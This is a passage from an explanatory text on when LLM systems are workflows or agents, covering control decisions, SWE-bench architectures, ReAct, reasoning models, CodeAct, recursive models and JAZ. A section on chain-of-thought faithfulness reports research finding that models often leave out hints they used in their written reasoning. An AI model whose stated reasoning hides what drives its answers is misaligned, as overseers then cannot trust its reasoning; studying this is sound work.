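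The workflow missed the cause only because its author hadn't thought to have it open other files. The author could add that step, and the workflow would then catch this kind of fault every time, still with exactly two model calls. But the next failure might come from a missing package or a changed server setting, each of which would need its own step. With the agent, nobody has to foresee these cases, but nothing in its loop made it test the function before answering. It could have stopped after reading `report.py` and given a plausible but wrong explanation, or used up its 20 calls on irrelevant files.

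### Dividing up control

Even in the last table the model didn't control everything. The developer chose the four tools and set the limit of 20 calls. "Control" covers several decisions, and a designer can give each one to the program or to the model:

| Decision | If the program makes it | If the model makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Code fixes the order or the branching rule | The reply names the next step |
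| Tool and inputs | Code always runs the same search | The model picks a tool and writes the query |
| Stopping | The run ends after three rounds, or when the tests pass | The run ends when a reply has no tool call |
| What stays in context | Code drops or shortens old results past a set length | The model decides what to save in notes and what to look up again |
| Time and budget | Code caps the steps, minutes or tokens | The model decides how much effort the task deserves |
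| Starting subagents | Code starts one for each changed file | The model decides how many to start and what each should do |
| Its own instructions and tools | The developer fixes them | The model writes new ones for the task |

Designers mix fixed workflows and agents freely. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests running an open-ended task, such as looking for security problems in a program, as a loop in which the model chooses every step, but code enforces the step limit and runs the checks that can end the loop. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on a commercial agent system, gives the model much more control. It divides control flow into creating subagents, calling them, communicating with the parent agent and using tools, and it leaves all four to the model. It argues that hard-coded workflows break when a task departs from the path their designers expected.

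Some accounts put these decisions on a single scale. Hugging Face's documentation for *smolagents*, its software library for building agents, rates systems from no stars to three. A system gets none if the model's output doesn't affect the program's flow, one if the output picks a branch, two if it picks a tool or decides whether to continue, and three if one agentic system can start another. The scale is a handy summary, but the decisions don't have to come in that order. In the table's one-line example of a multi-step agent, the model decides whether a loop continues and the program executes "the next step". The program could fix all of those steps in advance. A model can also choose tools freely without deciding when to stop.

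A model's control over the steps is also separate from its power to affect the outside world. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines public templates for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks. In some designs, the model's output directly triggers an outside action. In others, a rule written by the template's author decides whether the action happens, or the model only drafts or summarizes text. If a template has a model write an email and then sends it, the model has no choice of steps, but a customer still receives whatever it wrote. An agent that chooses its own steps might take 50 of them to research a reply and only be able to save a draft.

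### Hard cases

Prompt chaining, which the document pipeline uses, is the easiest case to classify. The programmer can add a gate between two calls, such as a check that ends the run if an outline has no conclusion. The system is still a workflow because the programmer wrote both the check and what happens after it.

A router lets a model make one decision that the program would otherwise make. For example, a model might read each customer message and pick one of four branches. It chooses the next step once, from a list that someone else wrote, and everything after that is fixed. Anthropic counts routing as a workflow, which fits the test of whether you can list the paths in advance. Adding branches doesn't change this much. Sending the message back to the router after each branch finishes, with "done" as one of the options, would change it, because the model could then combine branches in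 any order and decide when to end the run. Each branch would in effect be a tool.

In an evaluator loop, one model call writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the two alternate until a stopping rule is met. The program controls when the loop ends if the rule is "stop after three rounds" or "stop when the tests pass", but the model controls it if the rule is "stop when the evaluator approves", up to any limit the programmer has set. Either way, the model can only alternate between drafting and criticizing. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) therefore classifies Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods that improve an answer through repeated feedback, as workflows.

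Developers sometimes fix the alternation between proposing and checking because they don't trust the model to ask for criticism. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system in which a "Creator" proposes mathematical models of how materials behave and an "Inspector" checks them. Without checks, about one proposal in ten was physically invalid, even with Claude Opus 4.7. The developers therefore thought it unsafe to let the Creator decide whether a proposal needed inspection. Both parts still have some freedom within their own steps. The developers say this design suits the reliability of current models, and they don't expect any single balance between fixed steps and freedom to suit every system.

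The orchestrator pattern is the hardest of the standard patterns to classify. An orchestrator model splits a task into subtasks, other model calls carry them out, and the orchestrator combines the results. Anthropic classes this as a workflow, but also says that the subtasks "aren't pre-defined" and that the orchestrator works them out from the input. That seems inconsistent with defining workflows by their predefined code paths.

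A system in which an orchestrator model splits a task among worker models can be a workflow or an agent, depending on what happens after the split. If the orchestrator writes its list of subtasks only once, the run always goes through the same stages of splitting, working and combining, and the programmer has decided that each subtask gets one worker. The orchestrator has a lot of influence because it determines how many workers there are and what they do, but it can't change the plan in response to their results. This can reasonably be called a workflow. If the orchestrator can read the results and hand out more subtasks, it chooses its next action based on what has happened so far and decides when to stop, so it is an agent whose tools are other model calls.

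Anthropic's description fits both versions. Its advice on when to use each pattern doesn't separate them either, because it recommends orchestrators when you can't predict the subtasks and agents when you can't predict the number of steps. One of its orchestrator examples is a search that gathers and analyses information from several sources, where the first results often show what to look for next. *Workflow vs. Agent* handles plans better. If a model drafts a plan and the system follows it exactly, the result is a workflow that an AI wrote for one task. If the system can revise the plan partway through, it is at least partly an agent.

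AI-written workflows are now a commercial product. In spring 2026 Anthropic added "dynamic workflows" to Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude writes a script for the user's task, which then directs many subagents. It suggests using the feature for jobs such as searching an entire codebase for bugs. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness, so the feature is a real example of the last row in the table of decisions. Users can turn on a setting that lets Claude decide when a task needs such a script.

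In symbols, the model first draws a rule g from its own distribution, and g then determines the steps. This rule isn't a workflow under the definition given above, because people didn't write it, but it is under the one in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026), which defines a workflow by its prompts, its model-based components and the control flow that connects them, whoever wrote it. It is simplest to describe the whole session as an agent and the script as a workflow it made. The script keeps one of the main advantages of a workflow, that a user can read it and run it again, but lacks another, because nobody has tested it on earlier tasks.

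An agent told to follow a written procedure is the reverse case. Suppose a company gives an agent ten steps for handling a refund, and the agent follows them perfectly every time. Its trajectories would look just like those of a workflow with the same ten steps. It is still an agent, because if the model's output skipped from step 4 to step 7, the software would carry out step 7. As with the mouse and the cheese, watching what a system does may not be enough, and you have to ask what it would do if something were different.

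Qi and colleagues describe asking a model what to do next as "sampling a control-flow edge". Their example is a program that fetches eight web pages, summarizes each one and writes a report. A model controlling the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or finish early, while three lines of ordinary code would visit every page exactly once. The run has 17 steps: eight fetches, eight summaries and the report. If the model picks each step correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%. With a probability of 0.999, it rises to 98%.

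This calculation is a little unfair to agents, which can notice that a page is missing and go back for it. But Qi and colleagues are right that code can guarantee a step, while no wording of a prompt can. Code only guarantees that the program will run as written, so if its author forgot a step, the program will leave it out every time, as the failing-test workflow did with `dates.py`.

Many real systems put one kind inside the other. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes software for simulating debris flows, the fast slides of mud and rock that follow heavy rain. Agents prepare the input and process the results, where flexibility helps, and ordinary code runs the simulation. An agent can also contain a workflow, as when it decides to book a flight and hands the booking to a fixed script. You can usually classify each part of such a system as a workflow or an agent, but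 not the system as a whole.

### Eighty bug-fixing systems

SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A system receives one of these, along with the project's code, and has to write a change that passes tests it hasn't seen. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) classifies 80 approaches from the July 2025 public rankings for SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks that people had checked. Submitters don't have to explain how their systems work, so Martinez and Franch relied on papers, blog posts and notes in the submissions.

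They asked whether people had written the overall workflow, how much autonomy the system had over its path, and whether it contained no agents, one or several. They used three levels of autonomy. In fixed execution, people set the order of the stages, though an agent may work inside a stage. In scaffolded execution, people write the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model makes decisions within and across stages. Emergent execution has no predefined workflow.

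The three ways of handling the failing test have rough counterparts here. In the benchmark's original baseline, an ordinary text search picks out files and a model then writes a change. Agentless is a workflow that locates the fault, writes repairs and validates them. It uses a model at each stage, but the model never decides what comes next. SWE-agent gives a model commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and the model chooses one command at each step.

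The table gives the percentage of tasks that the entries in each group resolved. One approach can have several entries, for example with different models.

| Path | Agents | Verified: entries | Median | Best | Lite: entries | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 14 | 24.7 | 50.8 | 23 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Fixed | One | 4 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 0 | – | – |
| Fixed | Several | 5 | 63.4 | 75.2 | 8 | 36.7 | 60.3 |
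| Scaffolded | One | 10 | 56.0 | 70.8 | 16 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Scaffolded | Several | 15 | 40.6 | 74.4 | 10 | 31.8 | 48.3 |
| Emergent | One | 31 | 54.2 | 73.2 | 10 | 24.8 | 56.7 |
| Emergent | Several | 4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 2 | 36.5 | 43.0 |

Martinez and Franch conclude that no architecture consistently performed best. On Verified, the best fixed, scaffolded and emergent systems finished within two percentage points of one another. That gap is too small to mean much, especially since they cite an estimate that SWE-bench overstates success rates by 6.2 points on average because some incorrect changes pass its tests. Differences between architectures were not significant on Lite, and on Verified they were significant only between systems with no agents and three of the other groups.

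Emergent designs made up 12 of the 79 entries on Lite and 35 of the 99 on Verified, which had more of the recent entries. Another 26 entries across the two rankings had too little public information to classify.

Some of the systems that the researchers did classify are also hard to categorize. In CodeR, a "manager" agent picks one of four prewritten plans for each bug, so at the top level it is a router with four branches. Other agents then carry out the plan, choosing their own actions. Martinez and Franch call CodeR scaffolded. They put the later systems from the company nFactorial in the same category, even though they describe the agent as having full control over the execution flow, which sounds more like their definition of emergent.

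The scores also combine the effects of the architecture and the model. The group with no agents includes the benchmark's original baselines, the best of which used Claude 3 Opus and resolved 7% of the Verified tasks. These baselines lower the group's median for reasons that have little to do with who chose the steps. The model chose every step in two SWE-agent entries, but one resolved 23% of the Lite tasks and the other, which used the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, resolved 56.7%.

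## How a model can control its own reasoning

An agent such as SWE-agent controls its actions by choosing each command it runs. Between commands, its model may also reason in text, for example by comparing possible causes, making a plan or noting that the last attempt failed. The model controls this reasoning by choosing what to work out next, when to go back and when to stop. An action can change something outside the model and usually returns a result, while a step of reasoning only adds to the text the model works from.

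A model can control its own reasoning without controlling what the system does next, and the reverse is also possible. A model in a fixed pipeline may reason for thousands of tokens within a single call, and an agent can issue one command after another without writing any reasoning in between.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, people show the model how to reason. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote step-by-step solutions to eight arithmetic problems and put them in the prompt before a new problem. One new problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

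If x is the problem, the model draws each step z and then the answer y from distributions that depend on everything before them:

```
step i:  drawn from p( · | x, z1, ..., z(i−1))
answer:  drawn from p( · | x, z1, ..., zn)
```

Wei and colleagues checked whether the extra tokens alone explained the improvement. In one test, models wrote a row of dots before answering, and in another they wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no reasoning, so the steps seem to help because of what they contain and because they come before the answer. The method only helped very large models, with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

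People set the form of the reasoning here through examples that run straight from the question to the answer. The model chooses the content and number of the steps, but the examples don't show it how to abandon a bad start.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, handled bad starts with a search program outside the model. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each "thought" is one equation, so a solution takes three:

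```
states = [puzzle]
repeat 3 times:
    candidates = every state extended by each equation the model proposes
    scores = the model's rating of each candidate: sure, maybe or impossible
    states = the 5 best candidates
return the model's answer from the best state
```

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation. The search solved 74%, or 45% if it kept only one candidate at each step. Repeated attempts explain some of the improvement, since chain-of-thought prompting scored 49% when a game counted as solved if any of 100 separate chains was correct.

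For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a different search, which follows the most promising candidate and returns to the previous state when the model rates the current one as hopeless. The model's ratings influence where the search goes, but the program controls how many candidates the search keeps, when it goes back and when it stops. Tree of Thoughts is therefore a workflow by the earlier definitions, even though every step is reasoning.

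### ReAct

ReAct appeared seven months before Tree of Thoughts and gave more of the control to the model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start with an agent that has a set of possible actions A, and enlarge this to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is then an action that has no effect outside the model and brings back no result:

```
context = worked examples + task
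repeat until the step limit:
    step = model(context)
    context = context + step
    if step is an answer: return it
    if step is an outside action: context = context + its result
```

In question-answering tests, the examples alternated between thoughts and actions, so people largely decided when the model wrote a thought. In longer tasks, such as a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues used fewer thoughts and let the model choose when to write one.

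All the results below come from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. They are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly, and the ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts.

| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER: checking claims against Wikipedia | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
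| ALFWorld: household chores in a text game | 45 | – | 71 |
| WebShop: buying a product that fits a description | 30.1 | – | 40.0 |

ReAct, which combines reasoning with actions, did better than acting alone in all four tests, but not always better than reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs from ReAct and 50 from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

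These results are now mostly of historical interest, and their explanation is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that performance on tasks like ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than from alternating thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, also affected the results. If that is right, the people who wrote the examples controlled more of the reasoning than one would expect from the algorithm.

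### Reasoning models

A reasoning model learns in training to write a long chain of steps before it answers, so it doesn't need examples in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. For the first version, R1-Zero, the company started with a model it had not trained on worked solutions prepared for this purpose. It gave the model a template with instructions to write its reasoning and then its answer. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the template, but did not score the reasoning itself.

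The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and the training algorithm compared their rewards. An output with reward r received an advantage

```
A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)
```

Training made the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in outputs with a negative advantage less likely. For example, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If outputs that go back and check a sum are right more often, checking becomes more common, even though nobody specified it.

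R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its outputs grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one output, the model stops partway through an equation, writes "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over. The released model, R1, also learned from examples in a conversational style and got a reward for keeping to one language, so people had more influence on how its reasoning reads.

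A reasoning model's own output determines when it backtracks, checks a step or stops, without an outside program making these choices. The output can run up to a length limit that the developer sets. Developers can also choose the level of reasoning effort for many current models.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to take reasoning steps, such as checking a result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had base models write the text and used signals from their reasoning-trained versions to decide when to intervene. Each intervention changed the base model's internal activity to push it towards one of 5 to 15 kinds of step. Interventions on only about 5–12% of tokens closed roughly 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base models and their reasoning-trained versions.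 The figure was only 11% when the reasoning-trained versions had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, which suggests that imitation also teaches new kinds of step. The reasoning-trained model still had to run alongside the base model, so its choice of step may have supplied some knowledge as well as timing.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a signal inside a base model that triggers backtracking in the reasoning-trained version but not in the base model itself. The signal already existed before reasoning training connected it to backtracking.

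Models are far from perfect at learning when to backtrack. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that they backtrack too much on factual questions, where backtracking lowers their accuracy, and too little on unusual arithmetic such as 6 + 3 in base 7. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" reliably made models backtrack more. A developer can therefore change how a model reasons by supplying the first word, which the model normally produces itself.

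A model can also control its reasoning without showing it in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason through a series of internal states without writing any steps. In 32% of cases, a model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models seem to have been correcting a superficial first choice.

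Current agents control both their reasoning and their actions. The model in Codex, for example, can reason about each result before it picks another action. ReAct uses the same pattern, but the model now follows it mainly because of its training, some of which uses complete runs with tools.

### Reasoning by writing programs

An ordinary tool call carries out one step. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which each action is a piece of Python code. To find the cheapest of 20 phones, an agent using ordinary tool calls may have to request the prices one at a time, while a CodeAct agent can write a loop that requests all 20 and keeps the lowest. The loop is a small workflow written by the model, which cannot choose another action until the code finishes or fails.

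One experiment compared code with two other formats for actions, plain text and JSON (a standard format for structured data), on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 74% of the tasks with code, 54% with text and 52% with JSON, and it took about two fewer turns with code. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The weaker open models gained little from code, since none of them succeeded on more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

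Later systems also let this code call a language model. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), one coding session could start others to handle subtasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) also keeps the user's prompt out of the context window. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to look at parts of the prompt, and this code can pass those parts to further model calls. The run ends when the code sets a variable called `Final`.

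Comparing every pair of lines in a 1,000-line prompt takes 499,500 comparisons. That is far too many for a model to request one by one, but a short program with two nested loops can launch them all. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a pairwise comparison task, a task that needed nearly every line of a long list, and questions about 1,000 documents. Most of the extra model calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

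| System | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Nearly every line (131,000 tokens) | Nearly every pair (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarizes as its context fills | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with calls to another model | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Recursive model, no further calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
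| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The zeros in the first column come from systems that couldn't fit the documents in the context window. On that task, most of the improvement came from storing the prompt outside the window, and further calls added little. Calls mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every line or pair. The prompts in the last column fit easily into GPT-5's window, so lack of space doesn't explain why GPT-5 on its own failed there.

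Tree of Thoughts and recursive language models both divide a problem among many model calls. People wrote the program that does this in Tree of Thoughts, whereas a recursive language model writes its own for the task at hand, and could even write a tree search. People still give the model advice, such as the instruction to one such system in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) not to mark its answer as ready on the first turn without inspecting the prompt.

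### JAZ and control over history

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with JAZ, a framework whose central operation is `invoke`, a function with no prewritten code. Whenever a program calls `invoke`, the model receives the function's inputs, writes some code, sees what the code prints and continues until it returns a result.

The model's code can contain more `invoke` calls, so the model can start copies of itself as subagents. Everything the model sees is also a variable that its code can use, including the instructions and the record of the run so far. An agent whose context window is filling up can therefore hand over the rest of its work like this:

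```
return invoke(
    instructions = instructions,
    prev_history = __history__,
    progress     = "Finished the autumn term",
    next_steps   = "Register for spring courses")
```

The new subagent starts with a nearly empty context window. It can search the old history with code without having to read it. `__history__` refers to the complete record, so the model doesn't copy it out. Compaction alone would pass on only a summary.

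Li and colleagues tested this on StuLife, a simulation of a student's year with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. Every system used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Each figure is the average of six runs, or of three for the version that started fresh on every task.

| System | All graded tasks passed (%) | Long-range recall tasks passed (%) | Cost per run |
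|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct, starting afresh on every task | 52.5 | 24.8 | $4 |
| CodeAct with subagents | 63.3 | 38.5 | $14 |
| Letta/MemGPT, less searching | 71.0 | 61.5 | $45 |
| Letta/MemGPT, more searching | 72.8 | 66.6 | $94 |
| JAZ | 74.1 | 72.5 | $16 |

Letta/MemGPT is a specialized system that gives an agent tools for searching its past conversations. JAZ did only slightly better than Letta/MemGPT across all graded tasks, but on long-range recall it led by 6 to 11 points and cost much less. The gap between JAZ and CodeAct with subagents on these tasks was 34 points, about seven times its standard error.

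The comparison with CodeAct is well controlled because Li and colleagues built their CodeAct version from JAZ by removing the instructions and history from the variables, and they kept the prompts identical wherever they could. The CodeAct agents had to copy their instructions themselves each time they delegated. After several handovers, the copies had lost important parts, including the advice to keep a record of the run. One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. JAZ answered it correctly in five of six runs, in one case after 65 handovers, while CodeAct with subagents failed all 12 times.

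JAZ's agents managed their history with some prompting from the software. When the context window was 70% full, the software prompted the agent to delegate and gave it a code template for doing so. Another check kept the agent working if it tried to stop before attempting every task. The model chose what to put in the handover and how to search the record, but the software largely determined when it delegated and when it could stop.

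The second test used AppWorld, in which agents do everyday jobs in nine simulated apps. A GPT-5.4 agent supervised GPT-5.4 nano subagents on 417 tasks, received feedback on each task and tried to improve the subagents' instructions and tools. The comparison included ACE, a specialized system that improves an agent's prompt through a fixed cycle of reflection and editing.

| System | Tasks completed (%) | Standard error | Cost per run |
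|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct, no learning between tasks | 67.5 | 1.0 | $10 |
| CodeAct with subagents | 71.1 | 1.3 | $22 |
| ACE, learning from 10% of tasks | 69.9 | 1.4 | $31 |
| ACE, learning from all tasks in batches | 74.9 | 0.9 | $116 |
| JAZ | 74.2 | 2.1 | $21 |

JAZ did about as well as the more expensive version of ACE for less than a fifth of the price. Its three-point lead over CodeAct with subagents is too small, given the standard errors, to show that access to the history helped on this test. The supervising agents changed the subagents' instructions in all six runs and wrote new tools for them in five.

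Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that keeps the full history of a run in a log outside the context window. The agent searches the log with code and retrieves only the records it needs.

### Is a reasoning model without tools an agent?

A reasoning model working on a proof seems to meet the engineers' definition in one respect, because it chooses each step based on the previous ones. Nobody can list those steps in advance, and the model can change its approach or decide that it has finished. ReAct classes thoughts as actions. On that view, a reasoning model without tools is an agent with no outside actions to choose from.

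But treating thoughts as actions makes the category of agents very broad. A model builds every reply token by token, so even a one-line answer would count as an agent's work. You could require the steps to be long or to include backtracking, but then the difference between an agent and any other model would be how much it writes.

Most definitions also require some contact with an environment. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic models as ones that reason, act and interact. Willison's definition requires tools. Franklin and Graesser require a system's actions to affect what it senses later. A model that works alone on a proof senses nothing after the prompt. It can detect a contradiction in its own text, but not a missing file or a failed test.

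It is clearer to say that a reasoning model without tools controls its reasoning but isn't an agent, because the surrounding software calls the model once and doesn't carry out any step that the model chooses.

A recursive language model whose only tool is a Python session is harder to classify. It runs in a loop, and its code can return results the model didn't write, such as how often a name occurs in the prompt. That makes it an agent by Willison's definition and by the one used here. But it may have no way to affect anything except its own variables, so someone worried about harm could reasonably treat it more like a chatbot than an agent with access to a company's servers.

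### Does a written chain show that the model controls its reasoning?

When a model writes "wait, that's wrong" and changes its answer, its written steps seem to be directing its reasoning. They can only do this if they influence the answer. It is a separate question whether they also accurately describe the computation inside the model. Researchers discuss both questions under the term *faithfulness*.

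*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal case as a path from the prompt to the written chain of reasoning to the answer. The alternative is a shortcut, in which the prompt determines the answer directly and the chain only explains it afterward. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a perfectly consistent chain may be an after-the-fact explanation, so reading the chain can't always show which has happened. Telling the two apart requires changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

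Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran an experiment like this on three small, older models. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on simple mathematics problems, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. They also compared the effect of the same kind of numerical error on easy and hard problems, and on multi-step arithmetic it led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

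Jia and Mu conclude that written steps have little effect on the answer in easy tasks and more in hard ones. The claim about hard tasks is well supported. The claim about easy tasks is less certain, because a model that ignores an error in its steps and a model that silently corrects it both reach the right answer. Jia and Mu used another model to classify such cases, and the share it labeled "bypass" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on the wording. The DeepSeek reasoning model in the experiment followed errors less often, which could mean that it relied less on its written steps or that it checked them better.

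Wei and colleagues' early experiment also supports the view that written steps influence answers. The answers improved more when the reasoning came before them than when it came after.

There is stronger evidence that written chains of thought leave things out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests in which researchers slipped a hint into a question, and reasoning models that used the hint mentioned it only 1–20% of the time. It also cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, and a comparison of 12 open models in which measured faithfulness ranged from 40% to 90%. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines the internals of five models and finds that the concepts driving an answer don't always appear in the chain. Reasoning models do better than others in some tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study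 that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint.

A written chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence of control unless someone has tested whether changing it changes the answer. A model may still follow the chain for much of its work even if the chain leaves out an influence, such as a hint, just as a person can follow a plan without knowing everything that led them to it. A missing chain doesn't show a lack of control either, since the models that reason without text also backtrack.

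Code differs from prose in this respect. If a recursive language model writes a loop over 500 parts of its prompt, the software processes all 500 unless the program fails or a limit stops it. Comments in the code may give a misleading reason for the loop, but the loop still determines what happens next.

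## The argument that letting the model choose the steps makes it more capable

Developers who hand control to a model usually expect it to achieve more than the same model would in a fixed pipeline. People who think competition will favour agents over other kinds of AI expect this too. The argument for it has three premises:

1. An agent loop can imitate any fixed workflow that uses the same tools, so the best possible agent is at least as good as any workflow.
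2. On open-ended tasks, the right next step depends on findings that nobody could list in advance.
3. The model chooses its steps well enough to gain from this freedom.

Therefore an agent will do better than a workflow on open-ended tasks. The argument doesn't apply to tasks whose steps people already know, where an agent can at best match a good workflow.

### Imitating a workflow

In the earlier notation, a workflow follows a rule g that people wrote, and an agent draws each step from a policy π. Let V be the average score on some set of tasks. One possible policy always takes whatever step g would take, so it scores exactly as well as the workflow, and the best policy can't score worse:

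```
max over all policies of V(π)  ≥  V(g)
```

An agent can match a workflow only if it has everything the workflow has. The document pipeline starts each call with a short, clean prompt, while an agent's context fills up with old results. To imitate the pipeline exactly, the agent needs a tool that starts a fresh model call. It also needs enough tokens to choose each step, so it can match the workflow's results but usually costs more.

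The inequality applies to the best possible policy, but a developer has only the policies that a particular model follows under particular instructions. The model in Qi and colleagues' web-page example could imitate the simple program that never misses a page, but at 99% accuracy per step it fails to do so about one time in six.

Conversely, for any policy that picks steps at random, some fixed rule does at least as well by always taking the best step available. The best workflow and the best agent would therefore perform equally well if g could be any rule. In practice, people have to write g before the run, and they can write only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. The case for agents therefore depends on there being tasks that need a rule nobody can write.

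### Adapting without giving the model control

Suppose a test passed last month and fails now, and one of the 1,024 changes programmers made in between broke it. If you run the test on the code as it stood after change 512, you learn which half contains the bad change. The next test leaves 256 candidates, and after 10 tests only one is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If you had to pick all the versions to test before seeing any results, you would need 1,023 tests. Without the version after change 300, for example, you couldn't tell whether change 300 or change 301 was the bad one.

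Choosing each test based on the last result saves about 99% of the work here. (The saving depends on what you can ask. If you could ask for each binary digit of the culprit's number, ten questions fixed in advance would be enough.) But the search doesn't need a language model, because Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, can do it automatically with the command `git bisect`.

In the earlier example, a workflow that started with `git bisect` would have found the change to `dates.py`, provided the old versions still ran, even if its author had never thought of dates. The original workflow failed because its rule adapted too little, and a better rule in ordinary code would have fixed it.

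The premise about open-ended tasks therefore shows only that a system has to adapt. To justify putting the model in control, you also need to show that nobody can write down the rule for adapting. `git bisect` works because its author knew that every test would pass or fail, and what each result would mean. If the real cause is a changed server setting, the old versions of the code may all fail too, and the search can't find the cause. A person would notice this and look at the server, but a programmer can't write "look at whatever else might have changed" in ordinary code.

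A router handles some of the cases in between, as long as someone can list the kinds of problem in advance. It fails when a finding requires a step that isn't on the list.

The case for letting the model choose the steps is strongest for long tasks in which each step depends on what happened in earlier ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or model calls could work on them separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task, where "each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only if you know what you already tried. A rule written in advance would have to cover every sequence of fixes and results that could occur.

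### Errors over many steps

More freedom also gives the model more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and needs 20 steps, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But agents can notice mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n the number of steps. Then

```
chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n
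```

With e = 0.05, this gives:

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| Half | 60% | 8% | 27 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% | 138 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 95% | 1,386 |

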